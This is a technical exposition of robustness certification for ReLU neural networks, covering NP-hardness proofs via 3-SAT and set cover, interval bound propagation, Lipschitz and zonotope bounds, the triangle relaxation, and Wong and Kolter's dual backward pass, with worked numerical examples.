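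The encoding needs finite values of l and u. *Reachability in Simple Neural Networks* (Sälzer and Lange, 2022) points out that such bounds are sure to exist only if every input is bounded, as in a norm ball. The tightness of the bounds also matters. Solvers usually begin by letting z take any value between 0 and 1, which leaves an ordinary linear program. With l = −2 and u = 2, an input of a = 0 and z = 0.5 then allows h to be as large as 1, although the true output is 0. If the certifier has no tighter bounds than −1,000 and 1,000, the same setting allows h to reach 500. According to the survey *When Deep Learning Meets Polyhedral Theory* (2023), such weak relaxations often make solvers slow.

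Certifiers still use this encoding. Ladner and colleagues report that α,β-CROWN, the winning program in the 2026 verification competition, applies it to smaller networks. The encoding lets a solver rule out many patterns at once, but in the worst case the solver may still have to examine exponentially many.

### Turning a logical formula into a network

No known method avoids this exponential worst case, and complexity theory gives a strong reason to think that none exists. In this theory, an algorithm is efficient if it runs in polynomial time, meaning that its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the input's size. A yes-or-no problem is in the class NP if every "yes" has a short proof that a computer can check efficiently. It is NP-complete if it is in NP and an efficient algorithm for it would yield one for every problem in NP. Most computer scientists believe that no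 NP-complete problem has an efficient algorithm, a conjecture written P ≠ NP.

Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017), in *Reluplex*, set out to prove that it is NP-complete to decide whether a ReLU network has an input in a given region whose output meets given linear conditions. They started from 3-SAT, a standard NP-complete problem that asks whether true-or-false values exist that satisfy every clause of a formula, where each clause lists three alternatives. An example with four variables and three clauses is

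(X₀ or X₁ or X₂) and (not X₀ or X₁ or not X₂) and (not X₁ or X₂ or X₃).

Their proof contained errors, which Sälzer and Lange repaired. One of the repaired versions needs only a single hidden layer. It gives each variable an input xᵢ between 0 and 1, with 1 for true and 0 for false. The value of "not Xᵢ" is 1 − xᵢ. A clause is true if its three values add up to at least 1, so the ReLU

max(1 − sum of the clause's three values, 0)

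outputs 0 for a true clause and 1 for a false one. This output serves as a penalty.

Inputs between 0 and 1 would spoil the construction if nothing discouraged them. When every input is ½, the three values in each clause add up to 1.5, so no clause incurs a penalty, even in a formula that nobody can satisfy. The network therefore also computes |xᵢ − ½|, as the sum of the two ReLUs max(½ − xᵢ, 0) and max(xᵢ − ½, 0). This quantity is ½ when xᵢ is 0 or 1 and smaller in between. With n variables, one can set

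margin = n/2 − Σ|xᵢ − ½| + sum of the clause penalties.

The region is the ℓ∞ ball of radius ½ around the point where every input is ½. The margin is never negative in this region, and it is zero exactly when every input is 0 or 1 and every clause is true. The example formula gives a network with 2 × 4 + 3 = 11 ReLUs. At the centre, the margin is 2, so the network classifies the data point correctly. At (1, 0, 1, 0), the middle clause is false and the margin is 1. At (0, 1, 1, 0), all three clauses are true and the margin is 0, so this input is a counterexample. A certifier that can always determine whether such a counterexample exists also solves 3-SAT, and writing down the network takes hardly longer than writing down the formula.

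Katz and colleagues had tried to exclude intermediate inputs differently, by requiring max(ε − x, 0) + max(x − 1 + ε, 0) to lie between 0 and ε, where ε is a very small number rather than a radius. They claimed that only values of x near 0 or 1 pass this test, but x = ½ also passes because it gives 0. The input with every xᵢ = ½ therefore passes for every formula, satisfiable or not.

They also had to show that the problem belongs to NP. They offered the counterexample as the short proof, since anyone can check it by running the network, but did not show that its coordinates have few enough digits for the proof to be short. Sälzer and Lange instead use the activation pattern as the proof. Given the pattern, a linear program finds a suitable input, and a standard theorem limits how many digits that input needs.

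Their argument also shows that the difficulty comes from the number of ReLUs. If that number stays below a fixed constant, a certifier can try every pattern of active and inactive ReLUs in polynomial time, however many inputs the network has. With no such limit on the ReLUs, the problem remains NP-hard (at least as hard as every problem in NP) even if all weights and constants are restricted to three values, one negative, one zero and one positive.

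When a network fails on its region, a counterexample is a short proof of the failure. But if every network that is right on its region also had a short, easily checked certificate, then every unsatisfiable formula would have a short proof of unsatisfiability, which most complexity theorists doubt. If they are right, some correct predictions have only very long certificates, however good the certification program is.

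### Approximate answers

Approximating the smallest margin is no easier in the worst case. If the formula is satisfiable, the smallest margin in the construction above is 0. If it is unsatisfiable and each clause involves three different variables, the smallest margin is at least 1, because rounding each xᵢ of any input to the nearer of 0 and 1 makes some clause false. Moving from the rounded values back to the original input can reduce that clause's penalty, but it reduces Σ|xᵢ − ½| by at least as much, so the margin is still at least 1. An efficient algorithm that always estimated the smallest margin to within 0.4 would therefore solve 3-SAT.

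Froese and colleagues show that approximating a ReLU network's largest output within any multiplicative factor is also NP-hard. Even with a very loose factor, the algorithm must distinguish zero from a small positive number, which is already hard.

Weng and colleagues considered the radius instead of the margin. Let r₀ be the ℓ1 length of the smallest change that produces a wrong answer, and let r be a radius certified by an algorithm, so r ≤ r₀. They prove that, unless P = NP, no polynomial-time algorithm can guarantee a ratio r₀/r of at most (1 − o(1)) ln n for networks with n neurons, where o(1) is a quantity that shrinks to zero as n grows. For example, no such algorithm can guarantee a ratio of at most 0.99 ln n, which is about 9.1 at n = 10,000. The theorem concerns growing n, however, and does not rule out any ratio for a particular network.

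The proof uses set cover, the problem of choosing as few sets as possible from a collection so that together they contain all of n elements. In the simplest version of the network, every input is 0 or 1 and stands for one set, with 1 meaning that the set is chosen. For each element, a neuron computes

v = 1 − max(1 − number of chosen sets that contain the element, 0),

which is 1 if the choice covers the element and 0 otherwise. The output max(Σv − n + 1, 0) is positive only if every element is covered. Starting from the all-zero input, the ℓ1 length of a change is the number of sets chosen, so the smallest successful change is the smallest cover. Earlier work had shown that approximating the smallest cover within this ratio is NP-hard. Weng and colleagues extend the construction to real-valued inputs by adding a hidden neuron for each set.

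The theorem covers only the ℓ1 norm, and this proof doesn't work for the more common ℓ∞ ball. Switching on one input and switching on all of them both have ℓ∞ length 1, so the distance no longer equals the number of sets chosen.

### Few inputs and narrow networks

The constructions so far need one input per variable or set, so they leave open whether networks with few inputs are easy. Enumerating all the linear pieces takes roughly n^((ℓ−1)d) steps, where d is the number of inputs. This is practical for a shallow network with two inputs, but the exponent grows with d. Froese and colleagues show that this growth is essentially unavoidable for worst-case networks with a fixed number of layers. Their proof assumes the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a conjecture stronger than P ≠ NP, under which 3-SAT takes time exponential in the number of variables.

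If the network is deep, the problem is hard even with one input. In *Fractal Gadgets for Neural Networks*, Bournez, Cohen and colleagues (2026) prove that it is NP-complete for a single input between 0 and 1 and layers of only four neurons. They encode all the true-or-false values as one number, written in base 4 with the digit 1 for true and 3 for false. For example, the pair (true, false) becomes 1/4 + 3/16 = 0.4375. The network then extracts the digits one at a time, using more layers instead of the additional inputs used in earlier constructions.

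A ReLU network's output is continuous, so the network could not extract ordinary binary digits, where the leading digit changes abruptly at ½. Leaving out the digits 0 and 2 creates gaps between the valid numbers in which the output can change gradually. Another part of the network, two neurons wide, outputs zero only very close to the 2ⁿ valid numbers for n variables, so the construction can reject all other inputs. The problem is solvable in polynomial time with one neuron per layer. Its complexity is unknown for widths of two and three with arbitrary inputs between 0 and 1.

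### Linear models, decision trees and tree ensembles

Linear predictors remain easy at any size because they have a single piece, but *Security Properties of Neural Networks as Decision Problems* (2026) warns about extending this to uncertain weights. If the weights are known only to within some tolerance, however tight, verification can be as hard as deciding whether a system of polynomial equations and inequalities has a real solution, even for very simple networks. That problem is at least as hard as any in NP. In a network with several layers, the unknown weights multiply one another, so the problem is no longer linear.

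A single decision tree is also easy to certify, though it is far from linear. The tree compares one coordinate of the input at a time with a threshold until it reaches a leaf, which holds the predicted class. The inputs that lead to each leaf form a box. To certify a prediction on an ℓ∞ ball, a program checks, one coordinate at a time, whether the ball overlaps the box of any leaf with a different class. Suppose a tree predicts "safe" if x₁ is at least 0.5 and x₂ is below 0.4, and "unsafe" otherwise. At (0.7, 0.3), the nearest unsafe input is 0.1 away, so the prediction is certified for every radius below 0.1. The check takes time proportional to the number of leaves times the number of coordinates. A tree stores each box explicitly, but a ReLU network can have vastly more linear pieces than neurons.

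Tree ensembles, such as random forests and boosted trees, don't have this advantage because they add up the outputs of many trees, so the total depends on which leaf the input reaches in every tree. One hundred trees with eight leaves each have 8¹⁰⁰ = 2³⁰⁰ combinations of leaves, the same as the number of on/off patterns of 300 ReLUs, although many of these combinations are impossible because their leaves require contradictory conditions on the input.

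A reduction from 3-SAT again shows that certification is NP-hard, this time for tree ensembles. Each clause becomes a small tree that checks the clause's three literals in turn, counting a variable as true if its input is at least ½. The tree outputs 0 as soon as it finds a true literal and 1 if all three are false, so the sum over the trees is the number of false clauses. The margin is defined as this sum minus ½. It is positive on the whole region exactly when the formula is unsatisfiable, so certifying the ensemble decides whether the formula is satisfiable. The thresholds already round each input to true or false, so the construction needs no extra term to discourage intermediate inputs.

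### What worst-case hardness implies about trained networks

NP-completeness concerns the hardest networks of each size, and it doesn't show that networks trained on real data are among them. The weights in the proofs encode logical clauses, and ordinary training has no evident reason to produce such weights. In the technical report *Random Parameter Noise Does Not Make Exact ReLU Verification Easy*, Soltanalian (2026) argues that hard cases would remain even if a small random disturbance kept the weights from matching exactly.

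Soltanalian's networks encode formulas in which either some assignment satisfies all m clauses or every assignment violates at least a tenth of them. Telling these two cases apart is NP-hard too. The network's largest output is at least m/60 above a threshold in one case and at least m/60 below it in the other. Soltanalian adds independent Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 2⁻¹¹, about 0.0005, to every weight and constant. The combined effect of the noise grows more slowly with m than the gap does, and the noise changes the correct answer with probability at most e^(−m/8). If an exact certifier ran in polynomial time on average over the noise for every original network, there would therefore be an efficient randomised algorithm for every problem in NP.

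The noise is small compared with weights of up to 1, and the argument in its current form fails when the noise is about twice as large. Soltanalian explicitly does not claim that typical trained networks are hard to certify. His theorem rules out one general reason for optimism, but whether a given trained network is hard to certify still has to be determined by experiment.

Experiments suggest that the difficulty depends heavily on the region. In a small enough ball around most data points, every ReLU is stable, and the formula for linear predictors gives the exact answer. As the radius grows, more ReLUs become unstable. Katz and colleagues tested the ACAS Xu networks, which are designed to help aircraft avoid collisions. Each network has five inputs and 300 ReLUs. For one input, their program took 6 seconds to prove robustness at an ℓ∞ radius of 0.01 and 14,560 seconds, about four hours,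 at 0.1.

Four hours is still very little for a problem with up to 2³⁰⁰ patterns. Katz and colleagues often found that once they had fixed about 10% of the ReLUs as active or inactive, the resulting bounds determined the states of the rest. But their program ran out of time on some other properties of these networks, which are tiny compared with image classifiers. Approximate methods can also do much better than is possible in the worst case. On small trained networks, Weng and colleagues' fast algorithms certified radii within a factor of two to three of the exact value.

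## Enclosing the outputs with boxes and linear constraints

Computing the reachable set exactly can take exponential time, so a certifier can instead enclose it in a larger set with a simpler shape and check the margins over that set.

### The containment argument

Let the reachable set R be the set of scores f(x′) for all inputs x′ in B(x), and let the outer approximation O be any set that contains R. If every margin is positive at every point of O, then the predictor is correct on all of B(x). This is because the scores of any x′ in B(x) lie in R and therefore in O, so every margin at x′ is positive and the correct class has the highest score.

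A predictor can be robust even when the smallest margin over O is zero or negative. Because O contains R, the smallest margin over O is at most the smallest margin over R, and it may occur at an output that no input in B(x) produces. Anderson, Ma and colleagues (2020), in *Tightened Convex Relaxations for Neural Network Robustness Certification*, write this relation as an inequality between the optimal values of two optimisation problems and conclude that a failed bound does not settle whether the network is robust.

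Certifiers usually build O one layer at a time. Given a set that contains every vector one layer can output over the region, the certifier computes a set that contains everything the next layer can produce from the vectors in that set, including those the first layer cannot actually output. Repeating this step from B(x) to the scores gives an outer approximation of R. Zhao uses this induction to prove that such methods are sound. The general approach comes from abstract interpretation, a framework for analysing computer programs that the textbook *Introduction to Neural Network Verification* (2021) traces to work by Cousot and Cousot in 1977.

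The shape of the enclosing set affects how tight the bounds are and how much computation they take. *Analyzing Deep Neural Networks with Symbolic Propagation* (2019) encloses a small set in the plane with a box, a zonotope and a polygon. The box, which is the square from 0 to 2 in each direction, has area 4, the zonotope has area 3, and the polygon, with corners (1, 0), (2, 1), (1, 2) and (0, 2), has area 2. In n dimensions, a box takes only 2n numbers to store, but a general polytope may have exponentially many faces.

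### Interval bound propagation

Interval bound propagation (IBP) encloses each layer's outputs in a box. *On the Effectiveness of Interval Bound Propagation for Training Verifiably Robust Models* (Gowal, Dvijotham and colleagues, 2018) describes the box by a centre μ and a radius r, so neuron i's output lies between μᵢ − rᵢ and μᵢ + rᵢ. When the allowed inputs form an ℓ∞ ball of radius ε around x, the first box is that ball, with centre x and every radius equal to ε.

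A neuron in the next layer computes a = w · h + b from the outputs h of the layer before. Write each hᵢ as μᵢ + δᵢ, where δᵢ lies between −rᵢ and rᵢ. Then

a = w · μ + b + w₁δ₁ + w₂δ₂ + …

As in the linear classifier, the terms vary independently, so a lies within |w₁|r₁ + |w₂|r₂ + … of w · μ + b. For the whole layer,

new centre = Wμ + b,

new radius = |W|r,

where |W| is the weight matrix with every entry replaced by its absolute value. Subtracting the radius from the centre gives the lower bound l, and adding it gives the upper bound u.

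A ReLU's output never falls when its input rises, so an input between l and u gives an output between max(l, 0) and max(u, 0). The certifier converts these bounds back into a centre and a radius, then moves to the next layer. The ReLU can move the centre. For example, it maps [−2, 2], with centre 0, to [0, 2], with centre 1. The whole procedure takes about as much computation as running the network twice.

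The network in the earlier example has two inputs x₁ and x₂ between −1 and 1, ReLU inputs a₁ = x₁ + x₂ and a₂ = x₁ − x₂, ReLU outputs h₁ and h₂, and margin c − h₁ − h₂. The input box has centre (0, 0) and radius (1, 1). Each row of |W| is (1, 1), so a₁ and a₂ both have centre 0 and radius 2. Thus h₁ and h₂ lie between 0 and 2, and their sum is at most 4. IBP therefore gives a lower bound of c − 4 on the margin, whose exact minimum is c − 2.

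The bounds on h₁ and h₂ are each exact, but a box cannot express the dependence between the two ReLUs, so it includes the unreachable pair (2, 2).

The error can grow rapidly with depth. Suppose every layer uses the same matrix, with rows (1, 1) and (1, −1), and constants large enough to keep every ReLU active. Two such layers double each input's deviation, because the terms that mix x₁ and x₂ cancel. IBP does not account for this cancellation, so it multiplies the radius by 4. After 20 layers, the true radius has grown by a factor of 2¹⁰ = 1,024 and the IBP radius by a factor of 2²⁰, about a million. *Relaxation-Informed Training of Neural Network Surrogate Models* (Tsay, 2026) gives the same explanation for why interval bounds are loose in deep networks.

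Wong and Kolter measured a similar effect in a network with random weights, two inputs, two outputs and four hidden layers of 100 ReLUs. At ε = 0.05, the first score ranged only from 1.81 to 1.85 and the second from −1.33 to −1.29, so the first exceeded the second by a margin of at least 3.10. Propagating a separate range for each neuron gave bounds of −11.68 to 13.47 for the first score and −16.36 to 11.48 for the second, which allow a margin as low as −23.16.

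A certifier can avoid some of the loss of precision, with almost no extra computation, by bounding the difference between two scores directly instead of bounding each score separately. Suppose a hidden output h lies between 0 and 2, the correct class has score h + 1, and its rival has score h. The scores then range from 1 to 3 and from 0 to 2, so subtracting the rival's highest score from the correct class's lowest gives a lower bound of −1 on the margin. But the margin is (h + 1) − h = 1 for every h. Gowal and colleagues therefore combine the last layer's weights with the subtraction before they apply the interval bounds.

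How loose IBP's bounds are also depends on the network's weights. Gowal and colleagues trained networks for which the bounds are tight, and *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation* (Melis, Martínez Del Rincón and Sharma, 2026) still uses IBP in training.

### Lipschitz bounds

A function is L-Lipschitz if moving its input by a distance d moves its output by at most Ld. If the network's score vector is L-Lipschitz, the reachable set lies inside a ball of radius Lε around f(x). The certifier can also apply the Lipschitz bound directly to a margin m. If m is L-Lipschitz and m(x) is greater than Lε, the margin stays positive throughout the region. *Compact Circulant Layers with Spectral Priors* (2026) credits this argument to Hein and Andriushchenko in 2017 and Tsuzuku and colleagues in 2018.

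The usual way to find L is to multiply the operator norms of the layers' matrices. A matrix's operator norm is the largest factor by which it can lengthen a vector, so it limits how much the layer can increase the distance between two inputs. A ReLU cannot increase that distance, since max(s, 0) and max(t, 0) are never further apart than s and t. The product is therefore a valid L for the whole network. For a margin, *A Formally Verified Robustness Certifier for Neural Networks* (2025) replaces the last factor with the norm of the difference between the two classes' rows of the final matrix.

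In the ℓ∞ norm, the operator norm is the largest sum of absolute weights in any row. For the two-input network's hidden layer, this is 2. The margin weights (−1, −1) contribute another factor of 2, so L = 4. The margin is c at the centre, and the bound over the region is c − 4, the same as with IBP.

IBP is never worse than this product for an ℓ∞ ball, because it keeps a separate radius for each neuron instead of applying the largest possible growth to all of them. It can be much better when ReLUs are inactive. In the ball of radius 1 around (−3, 0), both ReLU inputs lie between −5 and −1, so both outputs are zero and the margin is exactly c. IBP finds this value, but the Lipschitz bound is still c − 4. The advantage of the Lipschitz bound is that a certifier computes L only once for the network. For each new data point, it then only has to run the network normally and compare the margins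 with Lε.

The choice of norm can change the result. The hidden layer's matrix multiplies every vector's Euclidean length by √2, and the margin weights have length √2, so the ℓ2 constant is L = 2. The corners of the square region lie a Euclidean distance √2 from its centre, so the margin can fall by at most 2√2, or about 2.83, well below IBP's bound of 4. The advantage usually shrinks with more inputs, because the ℓ2 ball enclosing an ℓ∞ ball of radius ε becomes relatively larger. For a 784-pixel image, its radius is 28ε.

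Calculating the ℓ2 operator norm also requires care, because a program can only approximate it, and an estimate that is too low could lead the certifier to approve a point that has a counterexample. According to *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution* (2026), the common method of power iteration approaches the true value from below, whereas Gram iteration approaches it from above.

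*Rethinking Lipschitz Neural Networks and Certified Robustness* (2022) proves that the radius certified from a margin and a Lipschitz constant is the largest possible from those two numbers alone, because some function with the same margin and constant has a counterexample at that distance. A method needs more information about the network to certify a larger radius.

### Zonotopes

Zonotopes can enclose a layer's outputs as well as describe an input region. A zonotope can record that several neurons depend on the same input, because neurons can share the coefficients βⱼ. A layer with weights W and bias b maps the centre c to Wc + b and each generator g to Wg, so the result is again a zonotope. This step is exact, so it adds no unreachable points.

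*Probabilistic Abstract Interpretation on Neural Networks via Grids Approximation* (2026) repeats an example from AI², a program that Gehr and colleagues introduced in 2018. The inputs are

x₁ = 1 + 0.5β₁ + 0.5β₂, x₂ = 2 + 0.5β₁ + 0.5β₃,

and the layer computes 2x₁ − x₂ and x₂. Substituting gives 2x₁ − x₂ = 0.5β₁ + β₂ − 0.5β₃, which lies between −2 and 2. A box records only that x₁ lies between 0 and 2 and x₂ between 1 and 3, which gives −3 to 3 for the same neuron. The zonotope does better because both inputs contain β₁ and part of it cancels.

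Stable ReLUs are also exact. For an unstable ReLU, the program encloses the possible pairs of input a and output h in a band between two parallel lines,

λa ≤ h ≤ λa − ul/(u − l), where λ = u/(u − l).

It needs a new generator to represent the position within the band. *Differential Zonotopes for Verifying Global Robustness of DNNs* (2026) adds one for every unstable ReLU in the network.

In the two-input network, l = −2 and u = 2, so each output lies between a/2 and a/2 + 1. With new coefficients β₃ and β₄, the sum of the ReLU outputs is

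h₁ + h₂ = (a₁ + a₂)/2 + 1 + β₃/2 + β₄/2 = x₁ + 1 + β₃/2 + β₄/2.

The input x₂ has cancelled, and the sum is at most 3. The zonotope improves the bound on the smallest margin from c − 4 to c − 3.

But the band also allows negative outputs, which a ReLU cannot produce. At a = −2, for instance, h can be as low as −1. If the margin were c + h₁ + h₂, the zonotope would give a lower bound of c − 1, while IBP would give the exact minimum, c. A certifier can compute both bounds and keep the better one, because the overlap of two outer approximations is also an outer approximation.

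### The triangle relaxation

The negative outputs disappear if the certifier uses the smallest convex set that contains the ReLU's graph. Between l and u, the graph consists of a flat segment from (l, 0) to (0, 0) and a sloping segment from (0, 0) to (u, u). The smallest convex set that contains both is the triangle with those three corners. Its two lower edges are the lines h = 0 and h = a. Its upper edge joins (l, 0) to (u, u) and has slope u/(u − l). The triangle is therefore the set of points with

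h ≥ 0, h ≥ a, h ≤ u(a − l)/(u − l).

Ehlers (2017), in *Formal Verification of Piece-Wise Linear Feed-Forward Neural Networks*, used these constraints to speed up an exact search. Wong and Kolter used them without the search to enclose the reachable set. The constraints also follow from the mixed-integer encoding. If the binary variable for a ReLU can take any value between 0 and 1, the pairs (a, h) that the encoding allows form exactly this triangle. *Zonotopic Analysis of Quantization Error in Neural Networks* (2026) describes a related refinement that adds two constraints to the zonotope's band to remove impossible outputs.

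To bound a margin, the certifier solves the following linear program:

minimise the margin, subject to

- each input lying between xᵢ − ε and xᵢ + ε,
- a = Wh + b for each layer, where h is the output of the layer before (or the input itself),
- h = a for each ReLU that is always active and h = 0 for each that is always inactive,
- h ≥ 0, h ≥ a and h ≤ u(a − l)/(u − l) for each unstable ReLU.

It solves one such program for each rival class. If every minimum is positive, the containment argument gives a certificate. If every ReLU is stable, the programs contain no relaxation and their minima are exact.

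Stable ReLUs need their own constraints because, as Anderson and colleagues point out, the triangle's inequalities would be unsound for them. With l = 1 and u = 3, for example, the inequalities become h ≥ a and h ≤ 1.5(a − 1), which only a = 3 can satisfy. A program with these constraints would exclude every input with a below 3, possibly including a counterexample.

For the two-input network, the upper edges of the two triangles are h₁ ≤ a₁/2 + 1 and h₂ ≤ a₂/2 + 1. Adding them gives

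h₁ + h₂ ≤ (a₁ + a₂)/2 + 2 = x₁ + 2 ≤ 3.

The program can reach 3, for instance at x = (1, 0) with both outputs set to 1.5, although the real outputs there are both 1. Its minimum is therefore c − 3. The four sets below show which pairs (h₁, h₂) are possible and which pairs each method allows.

| Set of pairs (h₁, h₂) | Area | Smallest sum | Largest sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reachable set | 2 | 0 | 2 |
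| Linear program with triangles | 3.5 | 0 | 3 |
| Box from IBP | 4 | 0 | 4 |
| Zonotope | 7 | −1 | 3 |

The zonotope has the largest area but gives a better upper bound on the sum than the box. A certificate depends on how far the set extends in the direction that lowers the margin, not on its area.

With c = 3.5, the triangle relaxation proves that the margin is at least 0.5, which certifies the prediction. IBP's lower bound is −0.5, which is too low to certify it. With c = 2.5, the bounds are −0.5 for the triangle relaxation and −1.5 for IBP, so neither method certifies the prediction, even though the true smallest margin is 0.5. Each triangle is the tightest convex set for its own ReLU, but the relaxation still allows a point near the upper edge of both triangles at once, which no real input reaches.

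Ehlers also gives linear constraints for max-pooling, an operation in image networks that outputs the largest of several inputs. The output d is at least each input cᵢ. If each input has a lower bound lᵢ, d is also at most the sum of the inputs, minus the sum of the lower bounds, plus the largest lower bound. This holds because d equals one of the inputs and every other input is at least its lower bound.

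### Finding the bounds layer by layer

The triangle's upper edge depends on l and u, so the certifier needs numerical values for both before it can set up the linear program. If l and u were variables in the program, u(a − l)/(u − l) would multiply and divide variables, and the constraint would no longer be linear. The bounds must also be valid. If a ReLU's input can exceed u, the constraints may exclude a reachable output, which would invalidate the proof.

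The formula for a linear function over an ℓ∞ ball gives exact bounds for the first hidden layer. The second layer's inputs depend on the first layer's outputs, so the certifier relaxes the first layer's ReLUs before it bounds the second layer's inputs. It repeats these steps layer by layer until it has bounded the scores.

Loose bounds early in the network lead to looser bounds on later layers. Suppose the two-input network has a second hidden layer with a neuron whose input is a₃ = h₁ + h₂ − 3. IBP bounds a₃ between −3 and 1, so its ReLU appears unstable. The linear program for the first layer bounds a₃ between −3 and 0, which proves that the ReLU always outputs 0. If the certifier kept the IBP bounds for this ReLU, the final program would allow it to output up to 0.75.

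Ehlers starts with interval bounds for every neuron, then tightens them by solving two linear programs per neuron, one for its smallest possible value and one for its largest. The new bounds give smaller triangles, so he can repeat the process. A triangle with bounds l and u has area |l|u/2, so halving both bounds reduces the area to a quarter.

He also adds the condition that a counterexample would have to meet, which can tighten the bounds enough to settle a case that the first program leaves open. With c = 2.5, a counterexample in the two-input network needs h₁ + h₂ ≥ 2.5. The first program showed that h₁ + h₂ ≤ x₁ + 2, so any counterexample has x₁ ≥ 0.5. Since x₂ lies between −1 and 1, both a₁ and a₂ are then at least −0.5. Replacing l = −2 with l = −0.5 gives new upper edges,

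h₁ ≤ 0.8a₁ + 0.4, h₂ ≤ 0.8a₂ + 0.4,

and hence h₁ + h₂ ≤ 1.6x₁ + 0.8 ≤ 2.4. This contradicts h₁ + h₂ ≥ 2.5, so no counterexample exists and the second round certifies the prediction. The new bounds need not hold for every input in the region, only for a counterexample. Unless P = NP, no polynomial number of such rounds can settle every network, because each round takes polynomial time.

The main obstacle is the number of linear programs. The smallest CIFAR-10 network in Gowal and colleagues' experiments has about 8,300 hidden neurons, so one round of tightening could require solving 16,600 programs for a single image, many of them with thousands of variables. Wong and Kolter avoid this computation by finding a lower bound on each program's minimum instead of solving the program.

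## Computing bounds by a backward pass through the network

Solving the linear programs exactly is slow, even if the certifier only bounds the margins. The 10,000 MNIST test images would need 90,000 programs, one for each rival class of each image. But a positive lower bound on the minimum is enough for a certificate, and Wong and Kolter compute a lower bound with a single backward pass through the network.

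### Lower bounds from the dual problem

Every linear program has a companion problem called its dual. When the original program minimises a quantity, each feasible solution of the dual proves a lower bound on that quantity. The solution gives a multiplier for each constraint, which must be non-negative for an inequality but can be any number for an equation. If adding the multiplied constraints cancels everything except the quantity and a constant, the constant is a lower bound.

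The last section gave such a proof for the two-input network, where a₁ = x₁ + x₂ and a₂ = x₁ − x₂. Adding the upper edges h₁ ≤ a₁/2 + 1 and h₂ ≤ a₂/2 + 1 to the limit x₁ ≤ 1 showed that the margin c − h₁ − h₂ is at least c − 3. These three inequalities have multiplier 1, and the others have multiplier 0.

The best multipliers give a bound equal to the program's exact minimum. Worse ones give a lower but still valid bound, so a certifier can choose the multipliers by a quick rule instead of optimising them. Skipping the optimisation in the original program would be unsound. For example, x = (0, 0) with h = (0, 0) satisfies every constraint and has margin c. With c = 1, a certifier that stopped there would report a positive margin, although the network's true smallest margin is −1.

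### Wong and Kolter's dual network

Wong and Kolter showed that the feasible solutions of this dual can themselves be written as a network, which runs from the scores back to the inputs. Suppose the original network has weights W₁, …, Wₖ and constants b₁, …, bₖ, and its last layer already subtracts the rival's score, so that its only output is the margin. The backward pass starts with νₖ = −1 and repeats

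ν̂ᵢ = Wᵢ₊₁ᵀ νᵢ₊₁

for i = k − 1 down to 0, where ᵀ swaps a matrix's rows and columns. The vector ν̂ᵢ has one entry for each output of layer i, and layer 0 is the input. An entry gives the amount by which the margin falls, in the relaxed network, when that output rises by 1. An attacker therefore gains from raising an output with a positive entry and from lowering one with a negative entry.

Before the next multiplication, the pass must convert the ν̂ for each ReLU's output h into a ν for its input a. There are three cases.

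- If the ReLU is always inactive, ν = 0, because its input has no effect on the margin.
- If it is always active, ν = ν̂, because its output equals its input.
- If it is unstable, ν = ν̂ · u/(u − l) when ν̂ is positive and ν = αν̂ when ν̂ is negative, where α may be any number between 0 and 1.

The unstable case follows from the triangle relaxation. When ν̂ is positive, the attacker wants h to be large, and the triangle's upper edge, with slope u/(u − l), limits how large it can be. When ν̂ is negative, the attacker wants h to be small. The two lower edges require h ≥ 0 and h ≥ a, so h ≥ αa for any α between 0 and 1, since αa is a weighted average of 0 and a.

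After the pass reaches the inputs, the lower bound on the margin is

J = −(ν₁ · b₁ + … + νₖ · bₖ) − ν̂₀ · x − ε‖ν̂₀‖₁ + Σ l · max(ν, 0),

where the last sum runs over the unstable ReLUs. The first term collects the effects of the layers' constants, and the second adds the effect of the data point x. The third is the largest reduction that an attacker can achieve inside the ℓ∞ ball, by the same formula as for a linear classifier. For another norm, only this term of J changes, and it uses the dual norm. The fourth term is zero or negative, since l is negative for every unstable ReLU. It accounts for the height of the triangle's upper edge, which passes above the true output of 0 when a = 0.

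Maximising J over all values of α gives exactly the minimum of the linear program. Wong and Kolter skip this maximisation and set α = u/(u − l) for every unstable ReLU. The backward pass then multiplies positive and negative entries by the same factor, so each ReLU layer acts as a diagonal matrix with entries 0, 1 or u/(u − l), and the whole pass is a product of matrices.

For the two-input network, the data point is (0, 0) and ε = 1. Both ReLUs have l = −2 and u = 2, so the slope is ½.

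| Step | Result |
|---|---|
| Start at the margin | ν₂ = −1 |
| Multiply by the margin weights (−1, −1) | ν̂₁ = (1, 1) |
| Pass through the unstable ReLUs | ν₁ = (½, ½) |
| Multiply by the first layer's weights | ν̂₀ = (½ + ½, ½ − ½) = (1, 0) |

The constants contribute c, the data point contributes 0, the ball subtracts 1, and each unstable ReLU adds −2 × ½ = −1. The total is c − 3, which matches the linear program's answer and is better than the c − 4 from IBP. It improves on IBP because the two effects of x₂ cancel in the second entry of ν̂₀.

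### Bounds for the hidden neurons

The pass requires l and u for every hidden ReLU, and Wong and Kolter compute these with the same method. They treat a hidden neuron's input as the margin, so J gives its lower bound l. The same calculation on the negative of that input gives the upper bound u. Because their slope is fixed, reversing the sign at the start reverses every ν, so the second calculation requires no new pass.

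As with the linear programs, the certifier computes bounds one layer at a time, from first to last. The bounds for one layer determine which of the three cases each of its ReLUs falls into, and so the slopes used in the backward pass from the next layer.

For the second-layer neuron with input a₃ = h₁ + h₂ − 3, the linear program gave a range of −3 to 0. The backward pass gives the same upper bound but a looser lower bound of −4, because with α = ½ it uses h₁ + h₂ ≥ (a₁ + a₂)/2 = x₁ ≥ −1. IBP gives a lower bound of −3 because it uses the fact that ReLU outputs are never negative. A certifier that keeps the better bound from each method recovers the linear program's range.

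### What the computation costs

Bounding one margin takes about as much work as running the network once. Most of the computation is for the hidden neurons, because each needs its own backward pass. Wong and Kolter reduce this work by reusing the matrix products from earlier layers and multiplying them by each new layer's weights. They must still keep separate products for the unstable ReLUs in each earlier layer, since the fourth term of J uses an individual ν for each one.

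For a network with 784 inputs and six hidden layers of 1,000 neurons, one forward pass takes about 5.8 million multiplications. Computing all the hidden bounds takes about 4.9 billion if 100 ReLUs in each layer are unstable, and 13.9 billion if all of them are. A larger radius makes more ReLUs unstable, so it slows the computation as well as loosening the bounds. When most ReLUs are unstable, doubling the width requires about eight times as many multiplications, and doubling the depth requires about four times as many.

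These computational requirements are acceptable for moderately sized networks. Zhang, Weng and colleagues (2018), in *Efficient Neural Network Robustness Certification with General Activation Functions*, report that a similar method certified a radius for a network of over 10,000 neurons in about a minute on one processor core.

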